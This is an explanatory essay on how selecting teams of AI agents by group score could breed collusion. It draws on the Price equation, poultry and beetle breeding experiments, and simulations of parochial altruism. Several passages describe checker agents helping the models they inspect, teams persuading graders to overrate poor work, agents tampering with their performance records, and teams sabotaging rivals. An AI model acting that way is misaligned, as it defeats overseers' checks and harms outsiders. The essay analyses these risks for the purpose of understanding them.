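# Can selection on groups of AI agents produce collusion instead of cooperation?

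## How selection acts on groups, and when cooperation counts as collusion

Group selection is change in a population that happens because some groups do better than others. Successful groups last longer, grow larger or found new groups, which spreads their members' habits. Biologists used the idea to explain altruism, behaviour that lowers an animal's own chances of surviving and reproducing but raises those of others. Altruism needed explaining because altruists should lose out to their selfish neighbours. The idea also applies to AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks with some independence, most of them now based on language models. Developers often run agents in teams and score the team's result. When they keep, copy or further train the best-scoring teams, they are selecting on groups, even if they don't think of it that way.

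Agents that survive selection on groups will probably be good teammates. Their help can benefit everyone, as when they catch errors in one another's code, or it can benefit only the team. Sellers who stop undercutting each other are cooperating, but their customers pay higher prices. An inspector who approves a friend's work without properly checking it is also cooperating. Which kind of help a given score produces depends partly on the agents and partly on arithmetic, which can be done exactly with the Price equation from evolutionary theory.

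### Unwanted cooperation

Most research on groups of AI agents tries to make them cooperate more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two ways that agents can cooperate too little. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In the survey's own experiment, two models, one fine-tuned on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules, had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. The survey's third type of failure is collusion, in which agents cooperate when someone has good reason to want them not to.

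Conflict often takes the form of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if none cooperates. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. This helps the user, but if every assistant does it, nobody can get a table. Agents resolve a social dilemma by cooperating, which here means acting in ways that benefit other agents, often to their own disadvantage.

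Collusion is harder to define. Hammond and colleagues note that no universal definition exists, but that the word generally refers to "secretive cooperation between two or more parties" at someone else's expense. For AI systems, they broaden this to unwanted cooperation for three reasons. It may make no sense to ascribe intent to a simple trading program, the law may not yet forbid what the program does, and agents that share exactly the same goal, and so have no incentive to compete, can still work together towards something their developers never wanted. The broader definition also does not require secrecy, since two programs can openly keep a price high.

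Here, collusion means cooperation among some agents that harms outsiders or defeats the purpose of their overseers. The in-group is the agents that share a score, an origin or a label and benefit from one another's help. An outsider is anyone affected by the group's behaviour whose losses are not part of the group's score. An overseer is a person or system whose job is to check, grade or stop the agents. Under these definitions, telling cooperation from collusion requires looking at who else bears the consequences, because how the agents treat one another is not enough to distinguish the two.

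Overseers get a separate mention because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, several methods for making AI safe depend on agents not cooperating. In adversarial training, one model looks for another's faults, and in many oversight schemes, one model helps to check another's work. A checker that helps the model it is inspecting makes the inspection worthless, even if no customer is harmed.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make such failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that appear only at the level of the collective) and weaknesses in multi-agent security. This report is about selection pressures, which are processes that keep, copy or reinforce some behaviours more than others according to a score. For today's AI systems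 the main one is gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. Developers also exert selection pressure when they copy a successful agent, as do users when they drop a poor one. When the score measures the group rather than each member, the process is called group-level optimization.

Selection pressure differs from competitive pressure. Hammond and colleagues observe that competitive pressure can be present even when nothing is able to adapt. Two trading programs whose code never changes may compete for every order, for example, but no selection takes place. The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner points out that selection also occurs among lineages that never compete, provided they grow at different rates. A developer can therefore put agents under strong selection without making them compete with each other.

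### The Price equation at two levels

George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published the equation that bears his name in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

The trait $z$ can be any numerical property of an agent. Here it is 1 for an agent that cooperates and 0 for one that does not, so its average $\bar z$ is the share of cooperators. Fitness, $w$, is the number of copies an agent leaves, divided by the average for the whole population. The first term is the covariance of trait and fitness, which measures how much they rise and fall together. It is calculated by multiplying each agent's difference from the average trait by its difference from the average fitness, then averaging the products. Gardner defines selection as this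 term. The second term, transmission, accounts for copies that differ from their originals, and is zero when copying is exact.

For a population divided into groups, the selection term splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) = \mathrm{Cov}(W_j, Z_j) + \mathrm{E}_j\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w_{jk}, z_{jk})\big]$$

$W_j$ is the average relative fitness in group $j$ and $Z_j$ is its share of cooperators. The first term measures between-group selection and is positive when groups with more cooperators do better. The second term measures within-group selection, which is how much better or worse member $k$ does within its group for cooperating, averaged over the groups. In a social dilemma the two terms have opposite signs, and Gardner stresses that the mathematics doesn't make either one stronger in general.

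A small example shows how they combine. Two groups have ten agents each, with eight cooperators in the first and two in the second, so half of the twenty agents cooperate. Every agent starts with a fitness of 5. Each cooperator loses 1 fitness and adds 0.3 to the fitness of every member of its group, including itself.

In the first group, everyone gains 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the cooperators end with a fitness of 6.4 and the other two with 7.4. In the second group, everyone gains 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the cooperators end with 4.6 and the other eight with 5.6. If fitness is the number of copies each agent leaves, the first group leaves 66 copies, of which 51.2 are cooperators, and the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 77.6%. The second group leaves 54 copies, of which 9.2 are cooperators, and their share falls from 20% to 17.0%. Although the cooperators' share falls in both groups, it rises in the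 whole population from 50% to 50.3% (60.4 of 120).

Average fitness is 6, and the two groups average 6.6 and 5.4, or 1.1 and 0.9 in relative terms. The first group is 0.1 above the average relative fitness and 0.3 above the average share of cooperators, and the second is below both averages by the same amounts, so the between-group term is 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.030. Within each group, a cooperator's relative fitness is lower than a non-cooperator's by one sixth. The variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both groups, so the within-group term is −0.16/6 = −0.027. The two terms sum to +0.003, which is the observed rise.

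Steven Frank's *The Price Equation Program* (2018) has a version of the equation that treats whole groups as the units and gives the second number more directly. That number is the average of each group's own loss (2.4 and 3.0 percentage points), weighted by the group's relative fitness, which is again a fall of 2.7 points.

The rise would not last if the same two groups continued for many rounds. Cooperators lose share within each group every round, so they would eventually die out. Between-group selection depends on differences between groups, and something has to keep recreating those differences.

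### Adding someone outside the groups

Suppose each act of cooperation also takes 4 from someone outside both groups, such as a customer. The cooperator gives its group 3 in total and loses 1, so the group's net gain is 2, which is less than the outsider's loss, and the act does more harm than good. But the outsider's loss doesn't change any number in the calculation, so cooperators still rise to 50.3%.

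Suppose next that the customer can retaliate by taking 0.1 from every member of a group for each cooperator in it. Members of the first group lose 0.8 each and members of the second lose 0.2. The between-group advantage shrinks, and the overall share of cooperators falls to 48.7%. The table also includes a case where the customer takes the same total, 10, but cannot tell the groups apart and so takes 0.5 from each of the twenty agents.

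| Case | Between groups | Within groups | Cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside is harmed | +0.030 | −0.027 | 50.3% |
| Outsider harmed, no response | +0.030 | −0.027 | 50.3% |
| Penalty of 0.1 per cooperator on each member | +0.016 | −0.029 | 48.7% |
| Same total penalty, spread evenly | +0.033 | −0.029 | 50.4% |

Harm changes the course of selection only when it lowers some agents' scores more than others'. A penalty that falls equally on everyone, as in the last row, doesn't change the differences between agents that selection acts on. It even makes cooperators spread slightly faster, because it lowers average fitness. The size of the harm matters very little. In this example, the harm to the customer is 4, but any penalty above about 0.022 per cooperator on each member, or 0.22 per act, makes cooperators decline instead of spread. A penalty on the cooperator alone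 would need to be only 0.08.

Selection does not favour harm for its own sake. If one kind of cooperator hurts customers and another does not, but both bring their group the same benefit, they will do equally well and chance will decide between them. But if the harmful kind brings slightly more, say 0.31 per member instead of 0.30, selection will favour it however large the customers' loss. The risk of collusion therefore depends heavily on whether a group can make money or raise its score at outsiders' expense, which it often can.

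The problem is worse for overseers, because fitness in the Price equation is whatever actually led to more copies, which may not be what the score's designer intended. A team that persuades its grader to give poor work a high grade has high fitness in the same sense as a team that does good work. The overseer's disappointment, like the customer's loss, has no effect on selection until somebody notices and changes the grade.

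*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) connects the equations for selection in animal populations to the training of AI agents, most of which do not breed. The selection term equals a slope (how steeply fitness rises with the trait) times the trait's variance. If a population of networks with slightly different internal settings narrows towards a single network, the slope becomes the gradient of the performance function, and with the right scaling the whole term becomes the step that gradient descent takes. Several other training methods are also special cases. This covers a team trained on a shared reward, which is one signal computed from the whole team's result. A loss to someone outside the team affects the gradient only if it is part of that result.

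Frank states that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It cannot predict what a network will learn. Frank's full formula also has terms for noise and for "bias", which includes momentum from earlier steps and pulls towards earlier settings, so behaviour can persist or change for reasons unrelated to the current score. The formula does not specify where training starts. A language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness to strangers, and a score that ignores strangers does not by itself erase what the model learned, though it does not protect it either.

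### How many groups, and how large

The worked example began with groups that already differed. A 2006 model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak explains how such differences arise. *Group selection and kin selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007) restates its assumptions. At each step, one individual in the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff. A cooperator pays a cost $c$ and provides a benefit $b$, which the other members of its group share. When a group reaches its maximum size $n$, usually a random member dies. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, and a randomly chosen group disappears so that the number of groups stays at $m$.

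Traulsen and Nowak ask whether a single cooperator, appearing among defectors, has a better chance of taking over the population than a newcomer whose behaviour makes no difference. It does when

$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{n}{m}$$

This simple form holds when payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, groups rarely split, $n$ and $m$ are both large, and nobody moves between groups. Migration adds a third term to the right-hand side, the probability that a newborn migrates divided by the probability that a full group splits.

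With 100 groups of 20, selection favours cooperation if the benefit exceeds 1.2 times the cost. With 10 groups of 100, the benefit has to exceed 11 times the cost, so cooperation evolves more easily in many small groups than in a few large ones. Because groups rarely split, each has time to become all cooperators or all defectors before it next divides, which makes the differences between groups as large as possible. A developer who runs many small teams, copies the winning teams whole and seldom moves agents between them comes fairly close to these conditions. In the formula, the benefit $b$ goes only to group members, and no term represents the behaviour's effects on anyone else.

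### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Biologists have argued for decades over whether any of this is group selection. In the rival account, W. D. Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness, or kin selection, helping spreads when it benefits relatives enough, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as $rb - c > 0$, where $r$ is relatedness, $b$ is the fitness the recipient gains, and $c$ is the fitness the helper loses. Gardner defines $r$ statistically, as the degree to which an individual's trait predicts its social partners' traits, so relatedness can also arise without family ties.

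Gardner argues that the two theories divide the same covariance in different ways, and that the long debate was "largely over nothing". In the worked example, both give the same result. In Frank's *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), relatedness equals the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The trait's total variance is 0.25 and its variance between groups is 0.09, so $r$ is 0.36. A cooperator gives its group 3 and loses 1, and 0.36 × 3 − 1 = +0.08, so cooperation spreads. With the customer's targeted penalty, the group receives only 2 per cooperator, and 0.36 × 2 − 1 = −0.28. Multiplying each result by the total variance and dividing by average fitness gives +0.003 and −0.013, the same values as in the group calculation.

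Traulsen and Nowak had presented their model as a process distinct from kin selection. Lehmann and colleagues derived the same condition from inclusive fitness, with relatedness within groups equal to 1, and concluded that the mechanism was clearly kin selection. They also found that it favours helpers so strongly because competition takes place strictly between groups. Where individuals compete with their neighbours for places, the relatives who receive help also crowd one another out, which can cancel some or all of the benefit.

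The critics continued to object. Woodford (2019) recounts in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* how a 2010 *Nature* article by Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson questioned the value of inclusive fitness theory and drew a reply with 137 signatures. Van Veelen (2020) argues in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction of change.

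Much of this depends on what $b$ and $c$ stand for. Kramer and Meunier explain in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016) that critics tend to read them as fixed payoffs, in which case the rule can fail when payoffs are not additive. Defenders read them as regression coefficients fitted to the observed fitnesses. Birch, in *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), grants that the criticisms damage the regression version as a tool for prediction but not as a way of organising research, which seems about right.

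In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) proposed to settle the matter with a family of Price-like equations, one for each possible model of how fitness depends on behaviour. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply to other recent critics that the supposed failures of inclusive fitness theory rest on misunderstanding. The point about non-additive payoffs is relevant to AI agents. If a cover-up among ten agents fails as soon as one talks, it is worth nothing when nine stay silent and a great deal when all ten do, so a fixed benefit $b$ per cooperator would describe it badly.

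In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) review 94 studies and argue that the dispute persists because the parties are answering different questions. Two models can be translated into each other and still give different causal explanations. The between-group term can be positive even when agents don't help each other, for instance when one team happens to have faster agents than another. A team's success under selection therefore does not prove that its members have learned to cooperate.

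Inclusive fitness and group selection both account for changes among the individuals under selection, so whichever is right, the customer in the example is left out. The customer belongs to no group $j$, has no relatedness $r$, and leaves no copies for a more general equation to count. The injury itself affects selection only if the injured party is a rival in the same contest. Selection can then favor it, because harming a competitor raises the relative fitness of everyone else in the contest, including those who inflict the harm. Gardner notes that relatedness can be negative, when partners are less alike than random members of the population, and that this discovery led to a theory of spite. Parochial altruism, which combines costly help to one's own group with hostility to other groups, follows the same logic.

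## Hens and beetles bred by the performance of their group

Breeding experiments are the most direct test of selection on groups, because the breeder decides what to measure and which groups reproduce. In two well-known experiments, William Muir bred hens from the cages with the best results and got birds that survived well in shared cages, while Michael Wade bred flour beetles from the smallest populations and, in the popular account, got beetles that ate the young.

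### Muir's hens

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 Muir started a selection experiment with White Leghorns, a breed kept for its eggs. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes the method: all the daughters of one father lived together in a cage, and Muir kept or rejected the whole family as breeding stock. The cages held nine birds each, according to a review of similar experiments, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. The score combined survival and egg production, as Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also titled *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, explain. They give the length of the programme as seven generations. Muir's figures cover the second to the sixth:

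| Annual result in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Multiplying days survived by eggs per day gives about 88 eggs for the second generation and 237 for the sixth, close to the recorded totals. Longer survival alone would have raised the total from about 88 to about 181, while faster laying alone would have raised it to about 115.

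The hens probably survived because they stopped injuring each other. Muir also kept an unselected control line in single-bird cages, where the hens could not peck each other, and 9.1% of them died in the year of the sixth generation. The selected hens died at almost the same rate despite living in groups. Muir concluded that trimming their beaks would not reduce deaths further. A control line in shared cages would have been a better comparison because housing or feed may have improved over the years, but such improvements seem unlikely to explain a fall in mortality from 68% to 8.8%.

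### Breeding from the best layers

The popular version of this experiment includes a second flock, bred from the most productive hen in each cage. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson writes that egg production in this flock fell and that after six generations Muir had "a nation of psychopaths", while breeding from the best cages raised production by 160%. The 160% matches Muir's figures, which show a rise from 91 to 237. The account of the second flock is less well supported, because the abstracts of the two 1996 papers don't mention it. The only other stocks they mention are the unselected control and a commercial strain.

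It is still plausible, for reasons that breeders can put into a formula. They use the term social genetic effects for the influence of one animal's genes on another animal's performance. Leaving chance aside, the output of hen $i$ is

$$P_i = D_i + \sum_{j \neq i} S_j$$

where $D_i$ is the effect of the hen's genes on its own laying and $S_j$ is the effect of cage mate $j$'s genes on hen $i$. In a cage of $n$ birds, a hen therefore contributes $D_i + (n-1)S_i$ to the total. Suppose an aggressive hen lays 10 extra eggs a year and costs each of its eight cage mates 2 eggs. It is the best layer in the cage, but the cage produces 6 fewer eggs because of it. If a breeder keeps choosing such hens until they fill every cage, each one gains 10 eggs from its own aggression and loses 16 to its neighbours'. Every hen then lays 6 fewer eggs than before, even though the breeder chose the best layer every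 time.

*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which applies the same reasoning to scientists' careers, reports that the most productive hens in a coop are the ones that peck and cannibalise the others. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports similar reversals in other species. Selecting individual plants for a large leaf area reduced leaf area, and selecting beetles for a high rate of emigration lowered the rate.

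Scoring individuals works better when group members are related. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes an experiment with Japanese quail in cages of 16. The breeders selected individual birds in two lines by their weight at 43 days. Birds in one line shared a cage with half-siblings, and birds in the other shared a cage with birds chosen at random. The response to selection was about ten times as large in the family cages as in the random cages, where it was not distinguishable from zero. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were also lower in the family cages, at 6.6% against 8.5%. A bird with aggressive genes tends to have aggressive relatives, so in a family cage it is attacked too, and it weighs less as a result.

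The AI agents in a team are often copies of one model, which makes them more alike than half-siblings. By the same logic, a developer who scores each agent separately may still be selecting for behaviour that serves the team, so avoiding team scores may not be enough to prevent group-level optimization.

### Wade's beetles

Flour beetles live in their food, so a small container of flour can hold a whole population. In an experiment published in 1976, Wade started each population with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one set of populations, those with the most adults supplied the founders for the next round, while in another set the founders came from those with the fewest. For comparison, Wade also kept populations with no selection between them.

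Selection worked in both directions within only three or four generations, and the selected populations at times differed from the comparison populations by more than 200%. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that Wade composed the groups at random and that selection on individuals was not effective. Relatedness made a great difference when breeders scored individual quail, but Wade changed the beetles without family groups because he scored each population as a whole.

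Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) made the low-number populations famous among people who work on AI safety. It begins with mid-twentieth-century biologists, such as Vero Wynne-Edwards, who thought that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They reasoned that groups whose members showed restraint would outlast groups that ate everything. According to Yudkowsky, Wade created the conditions this theory required by repeatedly selecting for small populations. But "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae", rather than restrain their breeding.

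Selection for small populations produced small populations, and cannibalism is a likely cause. Flour beetles naturally eat eggs and larvae of their own species. *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) studied a related flour beetle in which cannibalism has dramatic effects on population size. Laboratory strains with high and low rates of cannibalism had stayed distinct for more than two decades without selection. Cannibalism in that species is therefore heritable and strongly affects population size, the two conditions needed for selection on population size to act on it.

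However, a low count does not prove that cannibalism was the cause. The count would also be low if the beetles laid fewer eggs or developed too slowly to be adults on day 37, and several of these changes may have happened together. The claim about female larvae is the weakest part of the explanation. It does not appear in the abstract of Wade's 1976 paper and is best left out of any argument that depends on the experiment.

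Yudkowsky's account also leaves out the populations that Wade selected for high numbers. These beetles, of the same species and under the same procedure, became more numerous, which shows that selecting on groups does not in itself favour eating the young.

### The cheapest way to raise a score

Yudkowsky's main argument doesn't depend on the female larvae. The early group selectionists wanted nature to be harmonious, so when they asked what selection for small populations would produce, they thought of restraint and stopped looking. Someone without that preference would have listed every way a population can end up small, and would soon have thought of eating the young.

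A beetle that lays fewer eggs leaves fewer offspring than its neighbours, so selection within the population works against it. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs gets a meal and removes competitors of its own offspring. Both behaviours lower the count, and Wade's score did not distinguish between them. If both traits are present and heritable, cannibalism should spread more easily, because selection can favour it both within and between groups, but can favour laying fewer eggs only between groups.

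The easiest way for Muir's hens to improve was to become less aggressive. Two thirds of the birds were dying within a year, so no plausible increase in the rate of laying could have added as many eggs as keeping them alive. Consistent with this, most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the rate of laying kept rising by 4% per generation. Survival also counted directly toward the score, which was a second reason for it to improve first.

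According to the Price equation, a heritable trait spreads according to how closely it goes together with reproduction. Selection can only work with the variation that exists. If Muir's families had all been equally aggressive, rejecting the worst cages would not have made the next generation any gentler, however much gentleness would have raised the score. A breeder therefore can't predict the outcome from the score alone and also has to know what the animals already do.

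The hens and the beetles also differ in whether the group's score included the harm done by its members. When a hen was pecked to death, the cage's egg total fell. In the beetle populations selected for low numbers, Wade counted only adults, so an eaten larva improved the score. Although the larvae lived in the same flour, they were outsiders because harm to them didn't lower the score. Cannibalism isn't collusion, since the cannibals do nothing for one another, but it shows that a group's score can leave out harm even to its own members.

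Wilson and William Swenson selected communities of soil microbes by the size of the plants grown in them, though the plants were not members of the groups under selection. According to Prosocial World, they grew small plants called *Arabidopsis* in sterilised soil to which they had added six grams of living soil, with its millions of microbes. They then weighed the plants and used the soil from under the largest ones to start the next round of pots. In a separate treatment, they used the soil from under the smallest. Over several rounds, one line of microbial communities came to make plants larger and the other to make them smaller. Marín, Clark and colleagues report in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* that later researchers have used the method to breed soil communities that help plants tolerate drought and salt.

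### From breeding to software

The conditions a breeder can impose on groups are rare in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that make group selection most effective, which include small groups, rare migration, close relatedness within groups, and no breeding elsewhere by survivors of a failed group. The first two also help group selection in Traulsen and Nowak's model. Most biologists think all these conditions occur together too rarely to explain much cooperation in the wild. Sinervo (1997) points out in *Levels of Selection* that individuals also reproduce faster than groups do, and that a selfish newcomer's offspring can spread rapidly through a group of altruists.

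In a simulation that Yudkowsky cites, altruists survive only under narrow conditions. They persist alongside selfish individuals when altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3%, groups made up entirely of altruists are twice as fit as entirely selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups fill a fifth of the places left by deaths. The altruists disappear if groups have 50 members instead, or if altruism lowers fitness by 6%.

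Marín and colleagues, who include Wade, dispute the claim that group selection lacks evidence. They found 280 studies that support it, 180 in the laboratory and 100 in the field. Every experiment that imposed selection on laboratory populations got a rapid response. But the review counts a study as support if it measured selection at more than one level, whether or not selection was stronger at the group level, and its authors expect that studies with negative results often go unpublished. They also list ten field studies in which selection on individuals was stronger. The review makes a good case that group selection occurs in nature, and a much better one that it works when a person imposes it.

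Developers of AI agents can impose group selection as a breeder does, and a generation of agents can take minutes, whereas Muir's hen-breeding programme took years. Developers can also configure team size, copying and migration, so the usual objection to group selection, that its conditions hardly ever occur, has little force for software.

The comparison with animals is weaker in other respects. Muir selected among genetic differences already present in the flock, while a language model has habits learned from its training data, and further training can produce behaviour that no earlier version showed. Agents therefore have more shortcuts to a higher score, and these are harder to list in advance. Hens also could not tamper with the egg count. A team of agents with access to its own performance records can raise its score by tampering with them, which may be easier than doing the work.

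## A simulation in which altruism and hostility to outsiders evolve together

Muir and Wade chose which groups would reproduce. Nobody breeds people this way, but war can have a similar effect if the winners take the losers' land and raise their own children on it. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) used this idea, which goes back to Darwin, in a computer simulation of foragers who lived more than about 7,000 years ago. They wanted to find out how two traits that seem to disadvantage the individual could have become common. One is altruism towards one's own group. The other is parochialism, or hostility to other groups, which exposes people to danger and rules out trade with strangers. In the simulation, neither trait does well alone, but the two can spread together because they produce wars that the more altruistic groups tend to win.

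### Four types of forager

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 agents. Each agent is either an altruist or a non-altruist, and either parochial or tolerant, which gives four types. At the start all 520 agents are tolerant non-altruists. The other types appear through mutation, which gives each newborn a 0.5% chance of getting a random type.

Within each group, the agents face a social dilemma. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. Its own share is less than 0.001, so it would do better to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. Each group also meets one other group per generation. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant agent gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026 in all. Parochial agents gain nothing from a peaceful meeting, and no one gains from a hostile one.

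The table gives the payoffs in a group where half the members are altruists when it meets a group where half the members are tolerant.

| Type | Peaceful meeting | Hostile meeting, no war | Fights in a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | 0.000 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | 0.013 | 0.000 | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | 0.010 | 0.010 | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | 0.023 | 0.010 | No |

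Agents with higher payoffs have more children than others in their group, so in peacetime, selection within groups favours tolerant non-altruists. A generous group has no more children than a selfish one, because both have the same 26 places to fill. A quarter of each new generation also moves to a randomly chosen group, which reduces the differences between groups. Choi and Bowles describe their set-up as quite unfavourable to altruism, and I agree that it is when compared with the breeding experiments.

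### From a meeting to a war

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, a short document by Choi and Bowles, sets out the rules for meetings between groups. The probability of peace is the share of tolerant agents in one group times their share in the other, as though one random member from each side had to agree to it. Under this rule, 28% of meetings turn hostile when both groups are 85% tolerant, and 98% do when both are 15% tolerant.

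Hostility doesn't always lead to fighting. Only parochial altruists fight, because parochial non-altruists will not risk death for their group. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Then:

1. A hostile meeting becomes a war with probability $|\Delta|$, so evenly matched groups rarely fight.
2. The group with more fighters wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|\Delta|$. Otherwise the war ends in a draw.
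3. On both sides, each fighter dies with a probability of 14%.
4. If there is a winner, each remaining member of the losing group dies with probability $2.5\,|\Delta|$. A gap of 40 percentage points or more therefore wipes the losers out.
5. Children of the winning group take the places of the dead.

Suppose a group with 20 fighters meets a group with 5, and everyone else is a tolerant non-altruist. The meeting turns hostile with a probability of 81%, hostility leads to war with a probability of 58%, and the stronger side wins 79% of such wars, so about 37% of these meetings end in conquest. The winners lose 2.8 fighters on average, which lowers the share of altruists among them from 77% to 74%. All the losers die, and the survivors and their children fill all 52 places. Across the two groups, the share of altruists rises from 48% to about 74%. As in the worked example with the Price equation,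 the share of altruists falls within their own group but rises in the population as a whole, though here a single war raises the overall share by 26 points instead of a third of a point.

### Why each trait needs the other

If the only altruists are tolerant ones, no group has any fighters, so $\Delta$ is always zero and no war starts. Their generosity makes the group richer, but the group still has only 26 places and the non-altruists in it get more of them, so altruism declines.

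Parochial non-altruists help turn meetings with other groups hostile but don't fight, so their hostility brings no conquest. They earn the same as tolerant non-altruists in hostile meetings and less in peaceful ones.

An agent that is both altruistic and hostile to outsiders will start a quarrel and fight in it, which makes conquest possible. A fighter benefits from its group's improved chance of winning, but Choi and Bowles found that the risk of death far outweighs this benefit. In most states of the population, an agent that switched to fighting would lose more than the 0.01 an agent loses by being an altruist.

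Fighters spread anyway because evenly matched groups avoid war, so most wars set a group with many fighters against a group with few. The places won in a war go to the children of the winning group, most of whose members are fighters, while most of the deaths occur in the other group. Statistically, a fighter resembles the agents it dies for more than the agents it kills, which is the condition under which Hamilton's theory allows for both altruism and spite. Choi and Bowles did not use family ties to build this resemblance into the model. Agents mate at random within their group, and the child of a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist is equally likely to be any of the four types, so reproduction keeps separating altruism from hostility to outsiders.

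### Trading and warring populations

Over 50,000 generations, the population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of agents are altruists and about 15% are parochial. In the warlike state, both figures are about 85%. Parochial altruists make up 4% of the population near the peaceful state and two thirds near the warlike one. Choi and Bowles report that 24% of meetings are hostile in peaceful periods and three quarters in warlike ones. Their rule for hostility would give 98% if every group were 85% parochial. A commentary in Bownds's *Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) calls the two regimes "trader" and "warrior", and puts the frequency of war that sustains parochial altruism at 10 to 20% of encounters.

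The population seldom moves between these states, but a transition can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars are most frequent during transitions, when 40 to 70% of agents are parochial altruists and groups are often unevenly matched. They become rarer once nearly everyone is a fighter. In the warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population each generation, less than a third of the rate estimated for early humans from archaeological and ethnographic evidence, so the model doesn't rely on an implausible amount of killing. It does require fairly small groups and limited migration, because larger groups or more migrants make the groups more alike, which reduces both the number of fighters and the deaths in war.

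In these results, altruism is common only where hostility to outsiders is too. Choi and Bowles got this result partly by excluding other ways altruism could spread. In their simulation, groups cannot grow by being productive, and agents cannot build a reputation for helpfulness or reward one another for it. The simulation therefore shows that war can support altruism, but leaves open whether altruism could become common without war.

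Outsiders in this simulation compete for the same places, unlike the customer in the earlier worked example. Each death on the losing side therefore makes room for a winner's child. A developer who deletes losing teams of AI agents and fills their slots with copies of the winners creates the same kind of competition. If the teams can sabotage one another, selection will favour sabotage, even if the developer only wanted to reward good work.

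In 2011 Julián García and Jeroen van den Bergh published another model in which parochial altruism evolves through selection on individuals and groups at once. *Parochial reciprocity* (Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues, 2023) places it with Choi and Bowles's model among those in which costly aggression and costly cooperation reinforce each other. The results of these models depend on the assumption that groups compete, so that one group's loss can be another's gain. However, *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) used models and an experiment to show that competition between groups does not reliably support cooperation by itself.

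### Favouritism without war

In 2006, Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated the evolution of ethnocentrism, the habit of treating one's own group better than others, without including war. Their agents live on a grid and interact only with their neighbours. Each has a visible tag, such as a colour, and can help a neighbour by giving up some of its own chance to reproduce. Some agents help everyone (humanitarians), some help only agents with their own tag (ethnocentrics), some help only agents with other tags, and some help nobody. Children appear next to their parents and usually inherit both the tag and the strategy. Ethnocentrics come to dominate from a neutral start.

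The payoffs explain much of this. When an ethnocentric meets a humanitarian with a different tag, the humanitarian gives help and gets none back. When the two have the same tag, each helps the other. An ethnocentric therefore never does worse than a humanitarian in the same position, and it does better at the borders between groups. In the middle of its own group, it also does better than a purely selfish agent, because its neighbours are mostly relatives that help in return.

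Hammond and Axelrod themselves put more weight on free riders, agents that accept help and give none. They thought ethnocentrics were better at holding free riders back. Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, found little support for that explanation.

Agents in this model withhold help from outsiders, but selection cannot make them attack outsiders because no available action lowers a neighbour's score. Whether they help outsiders depends on the tags and the geography. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* removed the groups from the model and found that more cooperation evolved, so cooperation there does not depend on favouritism. It also found that Hammond and Axelrod's results were sensitive to assumptions about where agents live and whom they meet.

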